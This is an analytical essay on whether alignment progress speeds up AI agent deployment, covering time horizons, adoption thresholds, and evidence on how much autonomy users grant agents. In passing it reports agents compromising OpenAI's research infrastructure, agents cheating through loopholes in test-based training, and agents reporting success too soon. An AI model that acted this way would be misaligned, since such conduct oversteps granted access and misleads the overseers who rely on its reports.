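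Zhao used this to estimate k for single tasks. On METR's original task set, the estimates for the five frontier models were above 1. On the enlarged set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, but no model had a k clearly below 1. Zhao also shows that a separate analysis of the same data implies a k of about 1.6. In that analysis, requiring four successes in a row instead of one shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of a little over 2.3, whereas a constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of four.

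These estimates could also be skewed if runs that METR launched together shared a fault, such as a server problem, that made their results agree. Zhao dealt with this by comparing runs from different batches. A harder problem is that a high k may only mean that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of how hard it is for AI. To tell whether the hazard rises, researchers would have to run capable agents on the same task at several lengths, as Mittal and Wang and colleagues did with older models or shorter tasks.

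### What the shape does to the estimate

Halving the hazard at every point in a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/k), so the gain in months is the horizon's doubling time divided by k. The table is an illustrative calculation.

| k | Horizon after halving the hazard | Months gained, doubling every 3.6 months | Months gained, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2 times as long | 6.0 | 11.7 |
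| 1 | 2 times as long | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times as long | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 times as long | 1.8 | 3.5 |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the hazard must already be falling by about 11% a month at k = 0.6, 17% at k = 1 and 25% at k = 1.5. A one-off halving of the hazard therefore saves the most time when k is low.

This calculation uses the k for single tasks, whereas Hamilton's estimates describe the average over different tasks. In the example with easy and hard tasks, halving the hazard on every task makes agents as successful on ten-hour tasks as they used to be on five-hour ones. The horizon doubles, as it would with k = 1, even though a fit to the averages would give a k well below 1. Hamilton's 0.6 therefore implies a gain of six months only if the hazard falls as a task goes on, and the studies of single runs show little sign of that. A k between 1 and 2 seems more likely,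 which makes halving the hazard worth roughly two to three and a half months at the current pace. Hamilton's k is still useful for forecasting when agents will reach 99% success on a typical mix of jobs.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in other agents' work, and used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which corresponds to almost halving the hazard. That would be worth about three and a half months at k = 1, and a little over two at k = 1.5. On a software benchmark, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%, which is worth about 0.6 months at k = 1. Both gains require extra computing because the agent attempts each task several times.

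Few improvements reduce errors equally on every task, though the formula assumes they do. In the easy-and-hard example, the 50% horizon starts at about 2.9 hours. Halving the hazard only on the hard tasks lengthens it to about 4.5 hours, a gain of 2.4 months. Halving it only on the easy tasks lengthens it to about 3.5 hours, a gain of 1.1 months.

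## Is there a level of reliability at which adoption jumps?

A longer time horizon brings deployment forward only where it changes someone's decision to hand over a job. That decision depends heavily on how much time or money a person spends checking the agent's work. If the agent fails too often, checking and rerunning its work takes more time or money than doing the job by hand. The adoption threshold is the level of reliability at which handing over the job becomes worthwhile. A small gain in reliability that crosses this threshold can move a whole job to the agent at once.

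### A job with 20 steps

Suppose a job has 20 steps that each take a worker 5 minutes, so doing it by hand takes 100 minutes. If an agent does the job, the worker spends 30 minutes checking the result. Whenever the check turns up a fatal error, the agent runs the job again and the worker checks it again. With independent steps and per-step reliability q, a run succeeds with probability q²⁰, so the agent needs 1 ÷ q²⁰ runs on average:

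expected checking time = 30 ÷ q²⁰ minutes

| Per-step reliability | Chance that a run succeeds | Expected checking time | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 247 minutes | Worker |
| 94% | 29% | 103 minutes | Worker |
| 95% | 36% | 84 minutes | Agent |
| 97% | 54% | 55 minutes | Agent |
| 99% | 82% | 37 minutes | Agent |

Raising reliability from 94% to 95% moves the whole job to the agent. The time saved rises gradually, from zero at the threshold of about 94.2% to 16 minutes at 95%. A firm that has to train staff or rewrite its procedures would probably wait for larger savings.

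The agent becomes worth using when its chance of success exceeds the time it takes to check its work divided by the time it takes to do the job by hand, which is 30% here. The same rule applies if the worker does the job by hand after one failed run. That may be more realistic, because agents in METR's data tended to solve a given task every time or never, so a rerun would often fail too. In that case, the saving at 95% is only 6 minutes.

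The firm could also do the early steps by hand and give the agent the rest. If the check still takes 30 minutes, adoption still jumps almost as sharply. The firm gives the agent nothing until the agent's per-step reliability reaches about 94.05%, then gives it the last 16 steps, and gives it all 20 by 94.6%. The jump depends on the check being one fixed block of time. If the worker could check each step separately in a minute and a half, the agent would be worth using at any per-step reliability above 30%, and the firm would have adopted it long ago. But the agent would have to stop after every step, so it would have very little autonomy.

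Even if adoption jumps at a threshold, alignment progress that gets agents past it brings adoption forward only by the time they would otherwise have taken to reach it. Going from 94% to 95% reliability removes a sixth of the fatal errors, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would make that gain in about a month anyway. A firm that requires 95% would therefore hand over the job about a month early.

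Shorter checks also bring adoption forward. If clearer reports from the agent cut the check from 30 minutes to 20, the threshold falls from 94.2% to 92.3%. Adoption then comes about a month and a half sooner, the same gain as from removing a quarter of the errors. If instead the agent admits to half of its failed runs, so that the worker needn't check those, the expected checking time at 94% falls from 103 minutes to 67. The threshold falls to 91.7%, and adoption comes almost two months sooner. These are toy figures for one invented job, but they show how honest reporting could speed up adoption even if the agent fails as often as before.

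### Which steps go together

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to model a whole workflow. A firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps using as little of its workers' time as possible. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also run several consecutive steps as a chain, and the worker then checks only the last one. In the model, failures are independent, reruns are free, and checking a chain takes as long as checking its last step alone.

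Under these assumptions the firm may give AI a step that AI does badly. In one of their examples, the first of three steps takes 25 minutes to do by hand or 25 minutes to check, and AI succeeds 95% of the time. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. The third takes 8 minutes by hand or 4 to check, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. If the firm decides on each step separately, the worker does the first two and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 minutes on average. If AI runs all three as a chain, only 26% of runs succeed, but each run takes 4 minutes to check, so the average total is 15.6 minutes, including repeated runs.

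That result holds only if a 4-minute check of the last step reveals a mistake in the first step, which would take 25 minutes to check directly. This is doubtful for current agents because Rahman and colleagues found that the last step usually looks correct even when the run has failed. If checkers miss these errors, the firm has to check more thoroughly, and long chains are worth using only at higher reliability.

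The threshold also depends on the order of the steps, so two firms with identical steps can have different thresholds. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI gets right 70% of the time and two that it gets right 30% of the time. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

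The value of a small improvement depends on how close the firm is to a threshold. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until a general measure of AI quality reaches 0.5, so improvements below that are worth nothing. It then uses AI for the easier step, and at about 0.92 it chains the two steps. A gain of 0.01 in quality saves about 3 seconds of work just below 0.92 and about 75 seconds just above it, where the gain makes both steps more reliable.

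There is some evidence that firms group steps in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on which work tasks people use AI for with the order in which workers do those tasks. The steps that AI performed were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to perform them where it also performed the neighbouring steps. A language model supplied the order of tasks for most occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had documented. These results support the idea of chains but don't show how reliable AI has to be before firms form them.

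### Users who can't check each task

In the 20-step job, the worker checks every result. Many users can't do that and have to decide whether to rely on an AI system for a whole class of tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) derives an exact adoption threshold for these users. It models tasks as points along a line. The system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are small near those points and large in the middle of a long gap. Users know how good the system is on average but not where the gaps are.

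If λ is the density of known points, the average gap has length 1/λ. But a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ. The average squared error within a gap is a sixth of its length, which makes the expected error 1/(3λ). Users adopt the system if they can tolerate that much error:

tolerance ≥ 1 ÷ (3λ)

Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Gans multiplies it by 3λ to get a ratio, R, and users adopt when R is at least 1. A small improvement to the system that leaves R below 1 brings no adoption.

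Average scores can make a system look readier than it is. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who can cross safely only when the average underfoot is 6 metres or less would wrongly judge this bridge safe if they went by the 5-metre average.

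Adoption has no reliability threshold among users who can see how reliable the system is on each task, because they can limit its use to the tasks it does well. The table uses Gans's formulas to show the system's value to both kinds of user, as a share of what a system that never erred would be worth.

| R | User who sees only average quality | User who sees reliability on each task |
|---|---|---|
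| 0.5 | 0% | 18% |
| 1 | 0% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |

At R = 1 the first user gains nothing, and would need a system with about 50% more known points to do as well as the second user. If agents reported their uncertainty accurately, some could therefore be deployed well before they were good enough for people to trust blindly. Once R is well above 1, accurate reporting adds little.

The exact threshold comes from a model with strong simplifications, in which tasks differ along only one dimension, each answer is a single number, and users make one decision for all tasks. Gans doesn't test the model on data or apply it to agents that take many steps.

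### Reviewers with too much to do

In the models so far, the firm can always buy more reviewer time. In practice, a team of reviewers can fall behind. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies a system that gives each case, such as a possibly fraudulent card payment, a risk score. The firm then either accepts the automated decision or sends the case to a reviewer. The system's reliability drifts, so the same score sometimes means a higher chance of error.

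A firm minimizes its costs by sending a case to review if the expected cost of an automated error exceeds the review fee plus the cost of delaying the other cases in the queue. That delay costs more as the backlog grows, so the firm lets through without review some cases it would have reviewed on a quiet day. When reliability drifts down, the firm sends more cases to reviewers, provided the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion.

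Reviewer capacity also sets a hard limit. If the firm's safety standard requires people to review more cases than they can handle on average, the firm has to break the standard or let the queue grow indefinitely. In the simulation, ten cases arrive every minute and five reviewers each handle 1.2 a minute, for a total of 6, although Wang and Rachev put the total at 7.5. At 6 a minute, the system works only if no more than 60% of cases need review. An improvement that cut the share from 61% to 59% would make the system workable, while a cut from 80% to 78% would not.

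A busy review team could also well give agents more autonomy when neither alignment nor reliability has improved. In the simulation, reviewing every case whose expected error cost exceeded the review fee would mean about 6.6 cases a minute in normal periods and 8 during drift, so the firm has to let some through unreviewed. The best policy reduced severe errors to 2.5%, compared with 4.7% for one that ignored drift and 41% for one that used a single fixed cut-off. But the simulation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and it covers single decisions, not long tasks.

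### Deploying without the check

An adoption threshold holds deployment back only if firms insist on checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that cost pressure will lead many firms to skip the check. In their model, the cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling as computing power grows. The cost of verifying it doesn't:

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ the checker's experience

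The cost of verification may even rise, because people gain the experience needed to check agents' work by doing the junior work that agents take over. Firms use an agent when it costs less than a person's wage. If verification costs more than a firm is willing to pay, the firm deploys the agent unchecked. It collects the savings now, while much of the damage from failures falls on others or appears later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

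The 20-step job shows how this could happen. At 94% per-step reliability, 71% of runs fail, but releasing the work unchecked is still cheaper than 100 minutes of labour if a failure costs the firm less than 141 minutes of labour. At 99%, checked work costs 37 minutes, and the firm will skip the check if a failure costs it less than about 200 minutes. If customers bear most of the cost of failures, the firm's share could easily be below these limits.

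If Catalini and colleagues are right, the acceleration effect is smaller than the threshold models imply. A firm willing to deploy an unreliable agent wouldn't deploy a reliable one any sooner, so alignment work would reduce the damage without changing the date. But their argument is purely theoretical, and records of what users approve are better evidence than a model of what they should approve. In the formal model, a firm decides whether to deploy by comparing the agent's cost with a wage, ignoring what failures would cost it. A firm that had to compensate its customers would face something much more like the threshold in the 20-step job. Catalini and colleagues propose stricter liability as a remedy. They also point out that AI first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This suggests that the time needed for checking did hold back other uses,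 at least early on.

The person who decides to skip the check may be an employee who suffers little from any resulting errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a job by hand, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. The worker's best choice is always one of the three, so a small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can change which one is best.

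In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average by using the AI. A worker who is bad at checking delegates without checking if doing the job would take more than 1.4 units of effort. If the AI improves to 70%, this threshold falls to 0.7 units and more workers stop doing the job themselves. The firm does worse on each of these workers, because it loses more from failures than the worker does and gains less from the effort saved. A better AI can therefore bring unchecked delegation forward against the firm's interest. If delegating becomes more burdensome the more a worker does it, the switch is less abrupt and some workers delegate only part of the time.

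Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone got 14. The clinician took about a third less time with AI. With so few cases, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, and they don't present the example as a test of the model.

### Many jobs, many thresholds

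The threshold varies widely between jobs. The table applies the rule from the 20-step example to several invented jobs, each divided into 5-minute steps.

| Steps | Time by hand | Checking time | Per-step reliability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 74% |
| 20 | 100 minutes | 10 minutes | 89% |
| 20 | 100 minutes | 30 minutes | 94.2% |
| 100 | 500 minutes | 30 minutes | 97.2% |
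| 20 | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 97.5% |
| 100 | 500 minutes | 150 minutes | 98.8% |

As agents improve, they take over these jobs one after another. Over thousands of jobs the separate jumps blend into a fairly smooth curve, and there might be no visible threshold in the economy as a whole. The effect of a small gain in reliability depends on how many jobs have thresholds just above the present level. If 50 of a company's 1,000 jobs have thresholds between 94% and 95%, a one-point gain from 94% moves 50 jobs to agents about a month early. If only two do, the same gain moves two jobs early, also by about a month.

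The curve could still have a steep section if many thresholds were close together. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover agents below a certain success rate, or a new testing tool might make one kind of check cheap for every firm at once.

The best evidence so far points towards gradual change in reliability. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 language models on more than 6,000 work tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate fell only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length, and no group of tasks went suddenly from impossible to easy. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to over 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half, with similar gains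 on shorter and longer tasks.

These results also suggest that time horizons understate the value of reducing failures on such tasks. On METR's trend, a 25% cut in errors equals about a month and a half of progress. In this study, the failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so the same cut equals 11 to 14 months. The estimates differ because success in this study hardly depends on task length. A 25% cut in failures would make the tasks that models complete at a given success rate almost thirty times longer, so errors don't seem to compound across steps as they do in the 20-step job. The estimate of 11 to 14 months is probably too high for late 2026, because progress has sped up since the data end. It also comes from single written answers, some of which raters may have rejected as a matter of taste, and not from agents at work.

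Mertens and colleagues measured how often the models' work was good enough, but they didn't measure how reliable it must be before a firm hands over the job. The success rate depended heavily on the standard used. Across all the models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. They project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at the minimally sufficient standard. That would be enough for a job where the work can be checked quickly, but not for one that needs 99% reliability without any check.

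No published study seems to have measured how adoption thresholds for agents are distributed across jobs. The closest is a late 2023 survey of 461 tasks that computer vision might do, used in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026). For each task, at least five people estimated how often employees make mistakes, and the paper uses the average to set the accuracy an AI system would need. But a firm might accept a less accurate system if checking its work takes little effort, as in the 20-step job, or demand a more accurate one if no one will check. The tasks also involve classifying images, which takes one step, so we can't tell from the survey how many jobs agents would take over if they became slightly more reliable.

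## How far does the autonomy people grant agents lag behind what agents can do?

No study has measured how reliable an agent has to be before firms hand over a job, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published records of how much work people hand over now. Anthropic concluded from its records that agents could already handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. If the gap comes from distrust, alignment progress could bring deployment forward quickly, because an agent that behaves better could get more autonomy without becoming more skilled. If people are still learning to use agents, or agents lack skills that real work needs, alignment progress would do less.

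### What Claude Code users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from the API through which other companies build Claude models into their own products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but in the API data it sees only single tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, and can't link them into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

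Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This shift from approving to correcting makes it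 hard to say exactly how much autonomy has grown. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The API data show a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds, since Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But Anthropic can't see whether customers' staff review the work afterwards, so some agents that look unsupervised may not be.

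Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous. This alignment work shortens turns, at least at first, but it may be part of the reason experienced users feel able to stop approving every action.

### How good is the evidence for an overhang?

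Anthropic's main argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly. If capability alone set the limit, it reasons, each new model would have caused a sudden jump. But users don't all switch models on the same day, and they need time to find out what a new one can do, so a sudden gain in capability could easily produce a gradual rise in turn length over the following weeks. In that case, autonomy would still lag behind capability after each release, but only briefly.

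Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, while the longest turns became shorter. Anthropic suspects that the new users used the tool differently and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If such changes in users and their work can shorten the longest turns without any change in the models, they could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

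Turn length is also a poor measure of how much work an agent does. Anthropic sells a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn to about 18 minutes if output speed were the only limit. An agent that gets stuck repeating steps takes longer and achieves less. In 17% of interruptions, the user's reason was that Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

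Anthropic contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, and the difference in units may account for the whole gap. METR measures how long a task takes a person, so an agent that works seven times as fast would need only 43 minutes for a five-hour task. The median turn is far shorter, but most requests are probably small, such as renaming a variable, so short turns aren't good evidence that users are withholding autonomy.

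The differences between new and experienced users are better evidence, because people with access to the same models gave them different amounts of autonomy. But the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. Such users probably differed from casual ones from the start, and they ran many of their later sessions on newer models. Claude Code also asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may only reflect users learning to change that setting.

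Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic counts this as further evidence that agents can handle more autonomy than people grant them. It fits at least as well with staff granting agents more autonomy as the agents improved.

An overhang probably exists for many newer users, but these data don't show its size. Companies that sell agents also have a commercial interest in the idea. The Decoder, a news site, points out that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make a similar argument, and all three companies would gain if customers used their models more.

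### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports data on something closer to task difficulty. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the latest six months, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well be the ones where agents do worst.

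New figures followed in November, using a different method that counts only tasks agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows are a toy calculation that fits the Weibull curve Hamilton used to each month's two success rates, assuming typical task lengths of 3 and 6 hours.

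| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 37 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they finish at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. On the fitted curves, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time doubled every 3.7 months, and the length at which they succeed 80% of the time doubled every 4.3 months. Most of these fitted lengths are well outside the data's range of 2 to 8 hours, so they are very rough.

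OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they learned which tasks agents do well and stopped delegating the others, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. If they became more ambitious, the figures understate the improvement. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

Unassisted success rates depend partly on how closely people watch their agents. If a researcher steps in to correct an agent that would have recovered by itself, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success. A researcher who trusted the agent more might intervene less and see a higher rate from the same model.

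Researchers at OpenAI vary widely in how much they use agents. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seemed comfortable with many agents at once, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. They all work at the same company and know its models better than almost anyone outside, so differences in access are unlikely to explain the gap. Some of it comes from differences in their jobs, because OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure engineers as researchers.

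By October median spending had reached $2,400 a day, roughly four times the August figure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that over two thirds of researchers typically had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point of their day. Part of the increase in spending comes from a shift to more expensive models, but the hesitancy that Fortune described in September seems to have been fading quickly.

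### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

At 80% success, Naam found that extrapolated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as in-house horizons for OpenAI's own models and 41 times as long for Google's. The best model from any company on 1 September had an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The toy calculation above gives 10 minutes for OpenAI.

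One of three replies from critics that Naam records is that ECI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, may not be the best measure to extrapolate from. ECI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and Naam's conversion of that number into METR horizons adds error. Errors in the horizons themselves don't seem large enough to close the gap, since allowing for the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler estimated still leaves a 14-fold gap.

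Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. That could help explain the ratio of 133, which compares the best model anywhere with OpenAI's own experience, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's data. Anthropic has published less detail, so its in-house horizon is unknown. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work after a general instruction, while people oversee it. The 26% isn't a success rate, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's agents fail less.

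The last reply is that some real tasks are impossible. An engineer may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another company's software, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. Benchmark designers remove tasks like these, but including them can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The table shows a toy calculation in which an agent has a constant hazard rate on the possible tasks and always fails the impossible ones.

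| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, relative to no impossible tasks | 80% horizon, relative to no impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 53% |
| 15% | 77% | 27% |
| 19% | 70% | 6% |
| 20% or more | 68% or less | No 80% horizon |

If just under a fifth of the tasks were impossible, that alone could produce a 33-fold gap at 80% success while lowering the 50% horizon by only about a third. Tasks where a researcher would have stepped in no matter what the agent did have the same effect, because they can never count as unassisted successes.

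The gap between benchmark and in-house horizons appears to be smaller at 50% success than at 80%. At 80%, the extrapolated benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which implies a 50% benchmark horizon of roughly 26 to 40 hours. The in-house 50% horizon is about 2.3 hours, so the gap is still large, at a factor of about 11 to 17. Impossible tasks explain little of this gap.

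Naam also argues that the gap is growing, citing the slow rise of OpenAI's in-house horizon from June to October. Curves fitted to March through October suggest a pace closer to METR's. Both findings could be right if most of the in-house growth came in the spring. Either way, a benchmark horizon overstates the length of real tasks that agents finish alone, so comparing it with the autonomy users grant exaggerates the overhang.

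A further reason for the gap is that benchmarks favour work that a program can check. METR added more open-ended tasks in its November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on those that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it easiest to train models by reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and harder where success is vague or takes months to confirm.

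OpenAI's experience is similar. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced for researchers between January and August. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", though they also credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Poor judgment is mostly a capability problem. Slop is harder to classify because it can come from training that rewards work for looking finished, which is an alignment problem.

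### What practitioners say holds agents back

Surveys and usage records give some evidence of four kinds of constraint that stop people from giving agents more autonomy. Alignment work would affect some of these much more than others.

Reliability is the concern raised most often. In Stack Overflow's survey of software developers, only 29% trusted AI tools, 66% complained of code that was almost right, and 45% complained about the time it took to debug AI-generated code. Almost-right code is especially slow to fix because a person has to read all of it to find the fault. The survey asked about AI tools in general, so its results may not apply to the strongest agents. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people.

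In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Even if all of that 7% reflected distrust, which is unlikely, it would be a small share. Distrust probably shows up more in sessions where users approve every action, but Anthropic doesn't break down their reasons for doing so.

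Security measures restrict even agents that work well. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access and 11% of the time to get approval before acting. Companies impose some of these limits in direct response to alignment failures. OpenAI, for instance, tightened the environments in which its agents run after some agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. Companies might relax such limits if agents behaved better, but they would still need some of them to keep out human attackers.

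Cost matters more outside the AI companies. At $2,400 a day, agents for one researcher would cost about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but its customers do, and many firms can't spend nearly that much on each employee. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. Few firms elsewhere would make that trade now. Alignment work lowers the cost if it leads agents to waste fewer runs, but cheaper chips and smaller models probably lower it more.

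Integration means connecting an agent to the files, tools and unwritten knowledge that a job depends on. Much of the missing context is an integration problem, and the missing credentials are both an integration problem and a security problem. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Honest reporting by agents could help with checking, but they would still need to be connected to systems such as a hospital's records.

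### Trust, skill and familiarity in months

A toy calculation shows how the benefit of removing distrust depends on how much of the gap it causes. OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon and the one Naam extrapolated differ by a factor of 32, or five doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 18 months of progress. If distrust accounted for one of the five doublings, for example because researchers stepped in when they didn't need to, removing it would bring a given level of autonomy forward by 3.6 months. If it accounted for a tenth of a doubling, the gain would be 11 days.

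The evidence suggests that distrust explains a fairly small share of the gap, at least at OpenAI. Impossible tasks, which have nothing to do with distrust, can explain much of the gap at 80% success. Weak judgment and missing context probably explain much of the rest. Alignment progress may reduce some of these failures, such as agents abandoning a task early or reporting success too soon, but it would do so by helping agents finish more tasks, which the time-horizon conversion already counts.

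Distrust probably matters more for ordinary users, many of whom still approve every action. Anthropic's figures can't separate distrust from unfamiliarity, and the two are linked because people learn to trust an agent by watching it work. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time has to see about 300 successes in a row, which takes two months at five sessions a day. Developers often replace a model within a few months, so users may not finish checking one model before the next arrives.

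Whether this delay reduces how much alignment progress speeds up deployment depends on when the learning starts. If a user starts building up a track record with an agent only once a sufficiently reliable one is available, alignment work that delivers that agent a month sooner also lets the user hand over the job a month sooner, despite the delay. But if the user would need until next summer to learn how to manage agents, however reliable they are, a more reliable agent this winter won't bring the handover forward.

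People who already work with agents every day seem to learn to use them quickly. Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic analysis, and the median OpenAI researcher's use quadrupled in about two months. Unfamiliarity may therefore hold such users back for months rather than years, after which reliability and trust would matter more. In fields where agents are still rare, unfamiliarity and integration could remain the main constraints for longer, and alignment progress would have less effect on when agents are deployed.

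## How much of the gain comes from alignment work rather than raw capability?

The growth in agents' time horizons already reflects some alignment progress. Researchers have several ways to estimate how much, but none gives a full answer, partly because the question has more than one meaning.

### Why the credit depends on the order

The same training often changes both capability and alignment. Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. If the tests are strict, the agent becomes a better programmer and learns that honest work is rewarded, but if they have loopholes, it may get better at both programming and cheating. Training on human preferences also affects both capability and alignment. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) points out that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to please people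 may also make it far more capable.

Even with perfect measurements, the split between alignment and capability would depend on which improvement is counted first. As a toy example, suppose an agent completes a task only if it has the necessary skill and uses it as the user intended. Over a year, the share of tasks for which it has the skill rises from 50% to 80%, and the share on which it behaves as intended rises from 60% to 90%. If the two are independent, its success rate is the product of the two shares.

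| | Behaves as intended on 60% of tasks | Behaves as intended on 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill for 50% of tasks | 30% | 45% |
| Has the skill for 80% of tasks | 48% | 72% |

Success rises by 42 percentage points, from 30% to 72%. If alignment improves first, it adds 15 points and capability then adds 27. If capability improves first, it adds 18 points and alignment then adds 24. Alignment therefore accounts for 36% or 57% of the gain, depending on the order. The shares differ because better behaviour helps a more skilled agent more, so 9 of the 42 points appear only when both improve.

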